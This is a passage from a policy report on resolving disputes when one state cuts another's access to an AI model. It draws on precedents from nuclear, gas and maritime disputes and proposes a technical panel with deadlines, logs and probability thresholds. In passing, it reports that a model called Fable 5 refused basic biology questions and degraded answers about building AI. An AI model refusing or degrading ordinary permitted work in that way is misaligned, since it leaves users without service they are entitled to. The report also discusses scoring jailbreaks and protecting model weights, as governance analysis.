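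The Board has used its power to make urgent demands. On 9 February 1993 the agency's Director General asked North Korea for more information and access to two additional sites. According to an IAEA report, the Board decided 16 days later that this access was "essential and urgent". North Korea refused, and in March announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, 51 days after the original request, the Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. The Board used the same words about North Korea in a 2003 resolution, noting that the country had rejected earlier resolutions.

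Iran's response was more mixed. The Board called for "essential and urgent" action in September 2003, and the following month Iran promised to cooperate more fully and suspend uranium enrichment. It later resumed enrichment, and the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. Another urgent demand, in November 2022, achieved little. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council again, and Iran called the decision political and unlawful, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

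So the Board can act within weeks, faster than most bodies that rule on states. But a country with something serious to hide has more to lose from complying than from a finding against it. The Board's members are also governments, so a country that dislikes the result of a vote can dismiss it as politics. A panel of engineers would be less open to that complaint, though India's treatment of the Court of Arbitration suggests that independence alone would not prevent it.

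### The Iran deal's advisory board

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the EU to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The deal, known as the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was a set of political commitments that the Security Council endorsed in Resolution 2231.

Under paragraph 36, a participant that thought another was breaking the deal could complain to a Joint Commission of all the participants, which had 15 days to resolve the matter. Any participant could then take it to the foreign ministers, who had another 15 days. Instead of this step or alongside it, either side in the dispute could ask for an advisory board of three people, one appointed by each side and the third independent. The board had 15 days to give a "non-binding opinion", and the Joint Commission then had up to five days to consider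 it.

If the complaining member was still dissatisfied after these 35 days and considered the problem to be "significant non-performance", it could stop carrying out its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or both. Once notified, the Council had 30 days under paragraph 37 to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions relief in place. If it did not, the old UN sanctions came back. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so the United States, Britain or France could bring the sanctions back on its own.

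This arrangement is closer to letting a member act after a brief argument than to requiring it to comply while arbitration is pending. The advisory board could embarrass a member with a poor case but could not stop it from acting. The deal also did not specify who would choose the third person if the other two could not agree, a gap that could easily have used up the 15 days.

No member of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal is known to have convened its advisory board. The United States left the deal in May 2018 without using the dispute procedure. Iran began exceeding the limits a year later, and said it was responding to the American withdrawal and to Europe's failure to make up for it. In January 2020 Britain, France and Germany started the procedure against Iran, and the members then agreed to allow more time. A technical panel would have had little to find out, because IAEA inspectors were measuring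 Iran's enriched uranium and Iran did not deny the breaches. The dispute was about whether earlier breaches by others excused Iran's, a legal and political question.

On 28 August 2025, two months after Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, the three European governments notified the Security Council. On 19 September a resolution to continue the sanctions relief failed, with four of the 15 votes in favour. A Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the relief by six months failed on 26 September, also with four votes. The UN sanctions returned at 8 p.m. New York time the next day.

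Iran, Russia and China refused to recognise the return of the old sanctions. They argued that the Europeans had not completed the dispute procedure and had lost the right to use it by failing to keep their promises. In their view, Resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025, and the sanctions ended with it. The Europeans replied that they had started the procedure in 2020 and had tried for years to settle the dispute.

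The Europeans have the better argument on the wording. The advisory board was optional, and Resolution 2231 made the return of sanctions depend on what the complaining member "believes" about the other side's performance. It is still awkward that the Europeans relied in 2025 on a complaint from 2020. No court has automatic authority to settle the question, so each government decides for itself whether the sanctions are in force. An opinion from three respected outsiders would not have bound anyone, but it might have made one side's position harder to defend.

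### Four experts in the Straits of Johor

Singapore has reclaimed land from the sea for decades. In the early 2000s it was doing so at Tuas, in the west, and around the island of Pulau Tekong, in the east. Both sites are close to Malaysian waters in the narrow Straits of Johor. Malaysia complained that the work was changing currents, eroding its coast and harming fisheries. Singapore replied that its studies showed no serious effects across the border.

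Both countries belong to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which lets one member take many kinds of maritime dispute to arbitration without the other's further consent. Malaysia started an arbitration on 4 July 2003. Forming the panel would take months, but the Convention lets the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a standing court in Hamburg, order provisional measures in the meantime. On 5 September, Malaysia asked the tribunal to order a halt to work near Malaysian waters.

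On 8 October, 33 days later, the Tribunal unanimously ordered the two governments to set up a group of independent experts, who would have a year to study the effects of the reclamation and propose remedies. The experts were also to report early on the filling of Area D, a disputed area at Pulau Tekong. The order did not stop the reclamation, but it barred Singapore in the meantime from working in ways that might cause "irreparable prejudice" to Malaysia's rights or serious harm to the marine environment.

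Singapore had made this easier by promising at the hearing not to take any irreversible step towards building a stone wall around Area D before the study was finished. Its crews could keep working, and Malaysia knew that the new shoreline could still change. The Court of Arbitration in the Indus case made a similar distinction between reversible and irreversible work at Ratle, but took much longer to do so.

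The governments appointed four experts, who delivered a unanimous report in November 2004, about a month late. The experts identified 57 effects of the reclamation. Forty showed up in the computer model but would probably be undetectable in the sea, and suitable measures could deal with the other 17. The order did not make these findings binding, but the governments used them and signed a settlement on 26 April 2005. Singapore agreed to change the shoreline of Area D and pay 374,400 ringgit, then about $100,000, for Malaysian fishermen's losses. The arbitrators turned the settlement into an award that September without having to decide who was right.

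The experts deserve much of the credit, because both governments had chosen them and could present their findings at home as science. Their task also suited them, since they had to determine how the reclamation was affecting the water and how to limit those effects, not whether Singapore had broken the law. But the conditions were unusually favourable. Most of the effects were small, and the remedy cost Singapore little. The two countries were also used to settling disputes in court, and they jointly took a dispute over an island to the International Court of Justice in the same month that Malaysia began this arbitration.

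### How the four compare

| | Who decides | How fast | What binds in the meantime | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Charter, Article 7 | A conciliator chosen by the Secretary General | About four months, after other procedures | The transit country must keep existing flows going, then follow interim terms for up to 12 months | Nobody used it in 2009, and the gas stopped for 13 days |
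| Nuclear safeguards | The IAEA's Board, with arbitrators for some disputes | No fixed deadline; 16 days in 1993 | The country must act on an urgent demand | North Korea refused, Iran complied in part, and nobody went to arbitration |
| Iran deal | The complaining member, after optional advice | 35 days, then 30 at the Security Council | Existing commitments, until the complaining member stops performing | No known use of the advisory board; sanctions returned in 2025, and three countries reject their validity |
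| Straits of Johor | A standing court, advised by joint experts | 33 days for the order, 13 months for the report | Singapore must avoid irreparable harm | The governments settled in 2005 |

The deadlines in these agreements are a poor guide to how the agreements worked in practice. The Iran deal gave its experts 15 days, but no one appears to have appointed them. The Johor experts took 13 months, but their report settled the dispute because a court had protected Malaysia's position while they worked. That court already existed and could hear Malaysia's request without Singapore's permission. In January 2009 Verberg was willing to start at once, but he needed a request from one of the two governments.

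The agreements also required very different things of the party that had to comply. Singapore could continue most of its project under the Tribunal's order. Ukraine would have had to give up its leverage over Russia, and North Korea would have had to open sites it wanted to keep closed. If a provider had cut off a foreign country's access to AI to apply pressure, an order to restore it would be more like the Ukrainian and North Korean cases. If the provider had cut off access because of a security flaw, it might accept an order closer to the Johor one, such as restoring the parts of the service that the flaw did not affect while experts examined the rest.

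## Which parts of an AI cutoff claim a technical panel could decide

Engineers could settle some parts of a cutoff claim within days. Other parts depend on law or on how much risk a government will accept, and testing the system would not resolve them.

Suppose State A has promised State B 40 billion tokens a day from an advanced AI model in a data centre in A. (A token is a word or part of a word that the model reads or writes.) The agreement lets A reduce the service for security reasons, to comply with sanctions, or because B has misused it. On 3 March 2027, B's supply falls by 60%, to 16 billion tokens a day. A says it installed a filter to fix a security flaw. B alleges a cutoff and points out that the two governments argued over trade a week earlier.

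| Question | Engineers could establish | Lawyers would have to decide | Governments will want to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did A promise? | How much service each reading requires | Which reading is right | Little, once they have signed |
| What did B receive? | The amount and quality of the service | Whether a small shortfall counts | Which of their own records to disclose |
| What caused the fall? | Which change cut the supply, and who made it | Whether A answers for a company's actions | Why A acted |
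| Does an exception apply? | Whether the flaw is real and the fix works | What the exception covers | How much risk is acceptable |
| What remedy follows? | How soon the service could safely return | Which remedies the agreement allows | Whether to give up model weights |

### What did A promise?

Engineers can show how much depends on which of two readings of a promise is chosen, but they can't make that choice. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic sent any request its safety filter blocked to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. If A did the same, B might get its 40 billion tokens back, with 6 billion from a weaker model. Those 6 billion count toward the promise if A promised "40 billion tokens of advanced AI", but not if it promised 40 billion from a named model.

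*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users said the model refused basic biology questions. Others objected that they would soon have to pay extra once Fable had used half of their subscription allowance. An agreement that only counted tokens would not cover quality or price. Naming a model in the agreement would help with quality, but the developer may retire that model long before the agreement ends.

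### What did B receive?

Whether state A cut off or restricted state B's access to an AI system is mostly a question for engineers. The panel would need both sides' logs of requests and A's record of changes to its filters and limits. A may refuse to hand over its records because they could reveal other customers' activity or weaknesses in its security. The panel would also have to form quickly. Anthropic set a 30-day retention period for customer data from Fable 5, so a panel formed after six weeks might find the most useful records gone.

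A count of tokens would miss a reduction in the quality of answers. *Fable's Return and Fallout* notes that Fable 5, on its first release, gave degraded answers to questions about how to build powerful AI models. A provider could weaken all of B's answers in a similar way without changing their number or length.

The panel could check whether the model's performance had dropped by giving it a fixed set of tasks, as long as somebody had recorded its scores on them before the dispute began. Detecting a small drop would take many tasks. If the model used to solve 80% of them and now solves 76%, the panel couldn't distinguish the drop from chance with 100 tasks, but almost certainly could with 5,000.

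### What caused the fall?

Suppose the panel discovers that on 3 March A installed the filter for all its customers and also limited B's account to 16 billion tokens a day. Engineers test the changes separately and together.

| | No limit on B | Limit on B |
|---|---|---|
| Filter off | 40 billion tokens a day | 16 billion |
| Filter on | 34 billion | 16 billion |

The filter alone would have reduced B's supply by 6 billion tokens a day, and the limit alone would have reduced it by 24 billion. While the limit is in place, switching off the filter doesn't increase the supply. Engineers can report the supply with both measures, with each one alone, and with neither, but lawyers have to decide how the agreement treats overlapping causes. If the filter was justified and the limit was not, A should have supplied 34 billion tokens a day, which is 18 billion more than it did, and it owes B the difference.

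A comparison with other customers would also help. If they lost 15% of their service and B lost 60%, A probably singled B out.

The same comparison can clear a provider. A Microsoft outage that began on 12 November 2026 disrupted services in 74 countries and territories, according to The Korea Times' *Microsoft 'deeply sorry' as outage triggers global chaos* (2026). British health staff handling emergency calls could not pass on patients' details in the normal way, and New Zealand stopped processing visa applications. If only New Zealand had lost service, during a quarrel with Washington, its government would have had good reason to suspect a cutoff.

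A panel could have settled the cause of that outage, because the question was purely technical, but it might have taken time. On 13 November Microsoft blamed an earlier network upgrade, whose effects had surfaced after a more recent change. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* (2026) describes the fuller explanation Microsoft gave three days later. A dormant defect in gateway software had caused the outage, and Teams traffic and reduced server capacity had made it worse. Microsoft needed several days even with all the records, and its customers had only its own account of the cause.

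### The prosecutor's email

People still disagree about who cut off the email of Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). The United States imposed sanctions on him in February 2025. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email address.

Microsoft (2025) replied that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection, and had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor* gives another version, in which Microsoft argued that the court had moved Khan's email to Proton, a Swiss service.

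In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs that ending the service was "the ICC's decision" (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). He compared it to Parliament's IT department deciding whether an MP's email works. Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

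A panel could probably have established who disconnected Khan. Systems like Microsoft's normally record which administrator closed an account and when, so an engineer with access to the logs might have needed only a day. But no neutral body was responsible for finding out. When a member of the British parliament asked what the episode meant for the government's use of Microsoft products, ministers replied that it would be inappropriate to comment because Microsoft had strongly denied the reports (Parallel Parliament, *Microsoft*, 2025).

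The logs would not have settled who was responsible. If a court employee had closed the account because Microsoft warned that it would otherwise have to, the log would have shown the employee's name, although the pressure came from Microsoft and ultimately from Washington. The same problem arose in the 2009 gas crisis, when meters could show that the flow had stopped but not who was at fault.

Microsoft's defence also distinguishes the court, which kept its service, from its chief prosecutor, who lost his. An access guarantee should specify whether it protects each agency and user or only the state as a whole. Otherwise A could cut off B's cyber-defence agency and still deliver 40 billion tokens a day to everyone else in B.

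### Orders, companies and motives

A may argue that the company running the data centre reduced the service and that the government is not to blame. Engineers can find out which employee made the change, but lawyers have to decide whether A is responsible for the company's actions.

Companies can also do more than an order requires, especially when they are unsure what it covers. In June 2026, Anthropic shut off its models for Americans as well as for the foreigners the order covered. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned businesses that the controls could extend to foreign employees and to any automated system that sends requests to the restricted models. An engineer could list those systems, but whether the order covered each of them is a legal question. A might owe B for any reduction the company made out of excessive caution.

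The panel should probably not rule on A's motives. Engineers can determine that somebody lowered B's limit at 2:10 a.m. and left other customers' limits unchanged, but the reasons may be in cabinet papers that A will never disclose. B won't have to prove A's motive if the agreement treats any unexcused reduction as a breach.

### Was there a good security reason?

Engineers can test whether the flaw in A's model exists, whether the filter fixes it, and whether a smaller reduction would have worked as well. They would need an agreed way to measure how serious a flaw is. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards, on four criteria:

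- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

Engineers can fairly easily test the comparison with existing tools by giving the same task to weaker models. Anthropic did this with the flaw behind the June order, and a neutral panel could have repeated the test in a few days if it had the evidence. Anthropic itself at first had to work from a report that it believed to be the basis of the order because, by its account, the government had given it only verbal evidence as of 12 June.

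A test score can't determine when a cutoff is justified, because two groups could agree on every result and still disagree about whether to switch the model off. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers could release almost nothing new. American officials were more worried. Sobhan reports that on the day they lifted the controls, the director of the CIA compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

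The terms for ending the controls also covered much more than the flaw. According to Sobhan, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and to report malicious activity. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, added that his department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. A panel's finding that the flaw was minor would have helped Anthropic in the negotiations but might not have ended the controls.

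Governments often reserve judgments of this kind for themselves. The WTO's main agreement on trade in goods lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled on Ukraine's complaint about Russian limits on goods crossing Russia. The panel held that it could check whether the claimed emergency existed and whether the limits were plausibly connected to it. The United States disagrees and maintains that each country is the only judge of its own security.

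The 2019 ruling suggests a workable compromise for AI. A panel could decide whether the flaw is real and whether each measure has a plausible connection to it, and leave A to decide how much risk to accept. In the invented example, the filter would easily pass, but the limit on B's account probably would not unless A could explain why a flaw in the model called for limiting one customer.

### Did sanctions require it?

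Lawyers, rather than technical experts, would decide most of the questions raised by a sanctions exception. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49% owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara. Nayara argued in the Delhi High Court that neither American nor Indian law required an American company to stop serving an Indian one. Microsoft restored the service before the court decided the point.

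Nobody disputed that Microsoft had stopped Nayara's service. The disagreement was about whether EU sanctions applied. Those sanctions bind European companies, and they also cover any business that other companies do at least partly in the EU. Engineers could have checked whether Nayara's email passed through European data centres, but a lawyer would have had to say whether that was enough for the sanctions to apply.

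Engineers would have had even less to decide in October 2026, when the United States put the whole ICC under sanctions. *'Piece by piece'* (Quell, 2026) reports that the measures cut the court off from American technology companies and gave businesses six months to end their dealings with it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the aim was "crippling its ability to operate against us". The government had admitted both the cutoff and the motive, so no technical fact was in dispute.

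The Netherlands, which hosts the court, had discussed a possible response with the European Commission. The EU has a "blocking statute" that can forbid European companies to comply with foreign sanctions. If the EU applied it here, a European supplier with business in America could break US law by serving the court and EU law by refusing, and a panel of engineers couldn't resolve that conflict.

The most important point for A and B is whether A can rely on sanctions it imposes after signing the agreement. If it can, B's guarantee lasts only as long as A wants it to. The parties should settle this in the text.

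### Did B misuse the service?

Microsoft faced such a question with a government customer in 2025. On 6 August *The Guardian* published allegations that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, and Microsoft opened a review. In September it "ceased and disabled" some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Its president, Smith, announced this to employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* and added that every company decides what to offer its customers.

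Microsoft's review relied on the company's own business records and did not examine the contents of the unit's files. A panel could have used similar records to establish how much storage the unit had and which AI tools it used. Finding out what the unit was doing with them would have required reading an intelligence service's files, which hardly any government would allow. Lawyers would then have had to decide whether the unit's work was mass surveillance of civilians, which Microsoft's terms forbid.

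A provider may also exclude customers because of what they might do. In September 2025 Anthropic announced that it would not serve companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in China or other countries where it does not offer its products. It feared that governments could force such companies to share data or help intelligence services.

An accountant would be more useful than an engineer in a dispute over that rule, but might need a lawyer's help. Suppose a Chinese firm owns 60% of a company in Singapore, which owns 60% of the customer. Multiplying the two stakes gives the Chinese firm 36% of the customer, which is under the threshold. But the Chinese firm controls the Singapore company, which controls the customer. If the parties disagreed about whether the fear behind the rule was reasonable, each government would want to make the final decision itself.

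### From the findings to a remedy

If the panel finds that A had no excuse for limiting B's account, engineers can advise on how soon A could safely remove the limit and which users, such as hospitals, could get service back first. Engineers have no special expertise in deciding whether B should be compensated, and a government would want far more than an engineering opinion before it let anyone release model weights.

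### Who could sit on such a panel?

The UN already has a panel of AI experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. Its 40 members review research on the risks, opportunities and effects of AI, and their reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. The panel cannot investigate one state's complaint against another or order anyone to restore a service. Giving it those powers could damage its present work, because governments would be more careful about what they told experts who might later rule against them.

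Companies are closer to producing a standard a panel could apply. Anthropic is drafting its jailbreak scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and hopes it could become the start of a template for global coordination. In a later, more detailed draft, Anthropic asked governments, academics and civil society for criticism. Its June proposal does not name a neutral body to apply the scale.

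The companies would be poor judges because Amazon's researchers reported the flaw that led to the June order, and several of the partners sell competing models. Governments could still adopt a version of the scale and have independent engineers apply it. They would need to agree on the scale before a dispute, since each side will know which score it wants once the service has stopped.

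## Provisional binding findings on AI access: powers, deadlines and remedies

A standing panel could reasonably order State A to lift its limit on State B's account within a week of the cutoff. It should not be able to order the release of model weights that quickly. State A can reimpose a limit in minutes if a tribunal later sides with it, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a set of weights.

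No government is known to have created a panel of this kind, so the design below is a proposal, and the figures about A and B are invented. Rules and ideas from real agreements or published plans are attributed to their sources. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues for the kind of guarantee such a panel would apply. It notes that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy when they lost access in June 2026. It advises dependent states to negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies, and remedies. Someone would still have to decide whether a particular cutoff met the criteria.

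### Appointing the members

A and B should appoint the panel when they sign the agreement, because once A had cut off B's access, it would gain from every week without a panel. Three engineers and two lawyers would probably be enough. Any three of them could issue a first finding, as long as one is a lawyer. If each member received $10,000 a month, the retainers would come to $600,000 a year. At $5 per million tokens, B's 40 billion tokens a day would cost $73 million a year, so the retainers would add less than 1% to that cost.

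Finding suitable engineers would be harder than paying them. Most people who know how a leading AI service operates either work for a company that builds one, own shares in such a company or hope to work there. A panel without their expertise may not know where to look in the logs. The parties could accept former employees two years after they leave and require them to sell their shares. Three-year terms would also help, since an engineer's knowledge of these systems goes out of date quickly.

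*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a draft treaty to halt the most dangerous AI development. Under the treaty, both the state requesting an inspection and the state being inspected must approve the inspectors, and a technical body keeps lists of approved people. Approving candidates before a dispute makes it harder for a state to object to all of them once the service has stopped.

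If a seat stays empty for 14 days, an outsider should fill it. If that outsider does not act within another 14 days, a second outsider should fill it. The President of the International Court of Justice and the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration are plausible choices, because both already appoint arbitrators in disputes between states. Neither is an expert on AI, so they would have to choose from the agreed list.

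*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) points to the WTO's binding dispute procedure as a guide for AI. But the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body until, in December 2019, it had too few members to hear appeals. Members of an AI panel should therefore serve until their successors take office.

### Seeing the records without spreading them

The panel would need evidence from before the cutoff, and A would control most of it. A could send the panel a daily summary of B's account showing the number of tokens, the errors, the model version and any change to filters or limits. It could also send a cryptographic fingerprint of the full logs, a short code that would no longer match the logs if anyone altered an entry. A would keep the logs, and the panel could use the fingerprint months later to check that A had not rewritten them. A fingerprint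 can't show that the logs were accurate when A recorded them, so the panel would compare them with B's own records.

A panel with standing access to a leading AI service would be an obvious target for spies, and no tribunal can undo a leak. Members should therefore read the full logs on A's premises and take away only their conclusions. Under similar rules in the draft treaty, inspectors may pass on only what is relevant to the agreement, and foreign inspectors may get less physical access to more sensitive sites. The treaty also cites the IAEA, whose staff face criminal penalties for leaks. Those penalties may deter an employee, but they won't stop a foreign hacker, which is a good reason for the panel to hold as little information as possible.

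B also has secrets to protect, because the questions its cyber-defence agency asks the model would reveal which weaknesses the agency worries about. The panel should therefore work from counts and test results and not read the questions.

If A shows the panel a security flaw in confidence, the process is less fair to B, which cannot dispute evidence it has not seen. British courts use "special advocates" in some national security cases. These lawyers may see the secret material and argue against it, but may not discuss it with the person they represent. A panel could give B an engineer in the same role, though that engineer could not ask B's own staff whether A's explanation made sense.

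### A finding in days, then a better one

The draft treaty gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, its model, allows ten days for an explanation. The drafters chose a shorter period partly because they hoped governments would wait for a ruling before acting on their own. A claim that access has been cut off needs a slightly faster process, since people may depend on the service every day.

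| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 3 March | B's supply falls by 60% |
| 4 March | B files its claim, and the chair orders A to keep all records |
| 5 March | A acknowledges the claim |
| 7 March | A explains the cut and opens its logs |
| 9 March | The panel issues a first finding and, if justified, an interim order |
| 6 April | A fuller finding replaces the first, which otherwise lapses |
| 20 April | Last day to ask a tribunal for review |
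| 20 October | The tribunal's deadline |

Five days is a short time to investigate a complicated system. Microsoft took about that long to explain its own outage in November 2026. The first finding should therefore cover only how far the supply fell, which changes caused the fall, and whether A's explanation is plausible. If the evidence is too unclear for that, the panel can ask for more access before it orders anything else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists increasingly severe responses to ambiguous signs of a violation, starting with requests for clarification and focused investigations, and later temporary pauses and partial penalties.

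The first finding should also state what would change it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends this for decisions to publish model weights, and suggests a review after events such as the release of new foreign weights. For B's claim, such an event might be proof that attackers had used the flaw. An order that lapses after four weeks also gives the panel a reason to finish its work and reassures A that a hasty mistake will not last until October.

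### Restoring the service, and A's security

If the status quo meant the service on the day B complained, a power to preserve it would be useless to B, because the supply had already fallen to 16 billion tokens by then. The agreement should define the status quo as the average service over the 30 days before the disputed change.

The panel could restore access in stages. It could tell A to remove the limit on B's account and keep the new filter. B would then get 34 billion tokens a day while engineers examined the flaw.

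A will probably reply that no outsider can judge its security. If the agreement accepts that completely, A can end the guarantee by invoking the exception. If the panel can overrule A, few powerful governments will sign. Anthropic took a middle position while objecting to the June 2026 order against it, saying that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Washington has since drawn up a framework for advanced models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in October 2026 and that it was unclear whether it barred sharing models with foreign governments. If A's criteria are unpublished, B could hardly prove that A had broken them.

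Under one compromise, if A's head of government certified that restoring the service would endanger national security, the panel could not order A to restore it, but A would have to fund a substitute until the tribunal ruled. This leaves the judgment about risk to A and makes a false certification expensive. But a rich state could treat the payment as the price of breaking its promise. Patell and Guest argue that a penalty makes a promise credible only if it exceeds what even an aggressive government would expect to gain by breaking it. Since AI could make today's large sums look trivial, it would be safer to set A's obligation in computing capacity than in money.

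The guarantee should also cover informal pressure. Bove cites a Politico report that the Trump administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that the company's chief executive had resisted. Another company might have agreed, and B would then have lost the service without any government order to complain about. The agreement could make A responsible for any cut in access by a provider on its territory unless the provider had an ordinary commercial or technical reason that also applied to other customers.

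### If A stays away

The panel should be able to continue without A. Otherwise, A could stop any claim by not turning up, as India tried to do in the Ratle case. The objection is that a one-sided hearing produces weaker evidence and a result that the absent state finds easier to reject. The daily summaries would reduce the evidence problem, because the panel would already hold some of A's figures. It could also run tests through B's accounts without A's help.

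If one state withholds its logs, the panel may give the other state's account more weight, but it shouldn't treat the refusal as an admission, because a government may withhold logs that would expose a real flaw. The panel should reopen its finding whenever the state that withheld its logs later produces evidence.

### What a tribunal could change

B and A would both want a tribunal to be able to correct the panel, but deciding how much the tribunal may reconsider is harder. Governments would accept a full review more easily, but the tribunal would have to repeat technical work months later, when the provider may have replaced the model. A narrow review is faster but leaves more mistakes uncorrected.

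The agreement could let the panel's measurements stand unless they contained a manifest error, while the tribunal decided afresh what the agreement meant and whether A's excuse was good enough. If the panel found that the limit deprived B of 24 billion tokens a day, the tribunal would accept that figure and decide whether A had been entitled to impose the limit. The parties would no doubt argue about which findings counted as measurements. The low reversal rates of construction boards offer little guidance on how often a tribunal would disagree with the panel, since most of those boards' disputes were small.

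### How sure should the panel be?

Richard Posner gave a formula for deciding before all the facts are in, in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986). A small manufacturer of surgical staplers had ended its contract with an American distributor, and a trial judge had ordered it to honour the contract until trial. Posner, writing for the appeal court that upheld the order, reasoned that a judge who must act on an incomplete record should try to "minimize the costs of being mistaken".

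Let *p* be the probability that B's claim is true. Hr is the harm of wrongly refusing relief, and Hg is the harm of wrongly granting it. On average, refusing costs *p* × Hr and granting costs (1 − *p*) × Hg. The panel should therefore grant relief when

*p* × Hr > (1 − *p*) × Hg, or equivalently *p* > Hg / (Hg + Hr).

Suppose that wrongly leaving B without the service would do 10 units of harm, and wrongly restoring it would do 2. The threshold is 2/12, or about 0.17. If B asks for the model weights instead, and wrongly releasing them would do 190 units of harm, the threshold is 190/200, or 0.95.

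Nobody could measure these harms precisely, and Posner wrote that the factors "usually cannot be quantified". But the conclusions hold even if the estimates are far off. The threshold for restoring the service would pass one half only if the harm of wrongly restoring it were more than five times as large. The threshold for the weights would fall to one half only if the harm of refusing were 19 times as large.

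Posner counted only irreparable harm, which a later award of money would not compensate for. The stapler manufacturer was insolvent, so the distributor might never have collected damages. The distributor had posted a $5 million bond to cover the manufacturer's losses if the order proved wrong. In B's case, the formula should include harm to patients and to outsiders, such as other customers whom attackers could reach through the flaw. It should exclude the fees for extra tokens, because B can pay them later.

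The panel should apply the rule to each measure separately. Turning off the filter would give B just 6 billion more tokens a day, but it might expose every customer. If wrongly refusing the order would do 1.5 units of harm and wrongly granting it would do 20, the panel would need to be 93% sure before ordering A to turn off the filter.

The probability that B's claim is true depends on the law as well as the facts. Suppose the engineers are 90% sure that A singled B out, and the lawyers are 60% sure that the agreement forbids this. If the two judgments are independent, the probability that the claim is true is 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. That is more than high enough to justify restoring the service, but far too low to justify releasing the weights. A panel made up only of engineers could easily overlook the legal question and put the probability at 90%.

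### Weak claims and low thresholds

A threshold of 0.17 means the panel would sometimes order A to restore the service while believing that A was probably right. At a probability of 0.2, refusing would cause 2.0 units of harm on average and granting would cause 1.6. The order would therefore be correct under the rule, but a government that had to obey it might not be persuaded.

A low threshold also encourages strategic claims. B could complain whenever the service slowed, to embarrass A or to learn about A's security. The draft treaty limits inspections in any one country to 20 a year, and an access agreement could cap claims similarly. If B lost before the tribunal, it could be required to pay A's costs as well as the full price of the restored service. The panel should also give less weight to claims from a state whose earlier claims had failed.

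Another option is to require a minimum probability of, say, one in three for any order. That would make the panel's orders easier to defend, but it would leave B worse off. At a probability of 0.3, the expected harm is 3.0 units if the panel refuses the order and 1.4 if it grants it, so the minimum would more than double the expected harm. It might still be worth including if A would not sign without it.

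### Which remedies can a tribunal undo?

The panel should match each remedy to the stage at which it could tolerate being wrong.

| Remedy | Could a tribunal undo it? | Earliest stage |
|---|---|---|
| Keep records and admit the panel | Yes, except for secrets that leak | First days |
| Lift the limit on B's account | Mostly, though B keeps the answers it received | First finding |
| Pay for replacement capacity | Yes, B can repay the cost | First finding |
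| Pay part of B's losses | Yes, if B gives security | Fuller finding |
| Run the model on sealed hardware outside A | Only if the hardware is secure | Fuller finding |
| Release the weights | No | Final award |

Even restoring service is not fully reversible. If the service were later withdrawn, B would still know about any software flaws the model had found for it, and it might have used the model's answers to train its own model. A could reasonably ask the panel to exclude the riskiest uses and cap B's daily use at its earlier level.

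Releasing the weights is far riskier, and a promise about how B would use them would help little. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people allegedly used them that way anyway. It concludes that legal terms give little practical security once weights are public. Giving the weights to one government would put them in fewer hands than publishing them, but they could still be stolen from that government or passed to an ally.

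### A copy that B can use but not take

Secure hardware might one day offer a level of access to a model between an ordinary account and a full release of its weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that hardware guarding the weights could help states make promises about access that others can check. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes devices on which another state could use a model privately but could not extract its weights or remove its safeguards.

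Under that plan, the first state could not take the model back after sharing it. This would protect B well against another cutoff, but the tribunal must be able to reverse a provisional order. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* mentions offline licences that an authority can revoke. If the panel held the keys to such a licence, it could renew B's licence every 30 days until the tribunal ruled, then extend it or let it expire.

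The device's security matters a great deal, because B might have the machines in its own building and a strong reason to break into them. Suppose there is a 5% chance that B would extract the weights, which would do 190 units of harm. With the 2 units of harm from the service itself, the expected harm is 2 + 0.05 × 190, or 11.5. If refusing would do 10 units of harm, the threshold is 11.5/(11.5 + 10), or about 0.53. That threshold could suit a fuller finding after four weeks. If the chance of extraction were 50%, the threshold would rise to 0.91. According to the draft treaty, current technology for monitoring chips remotely probably has flaws that the chips' owners could exploit, so for now the higher figure may be more accurate. Putting the machines in a neutral country would reduce the risk.

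### Could waiting make the guarantee worthless?

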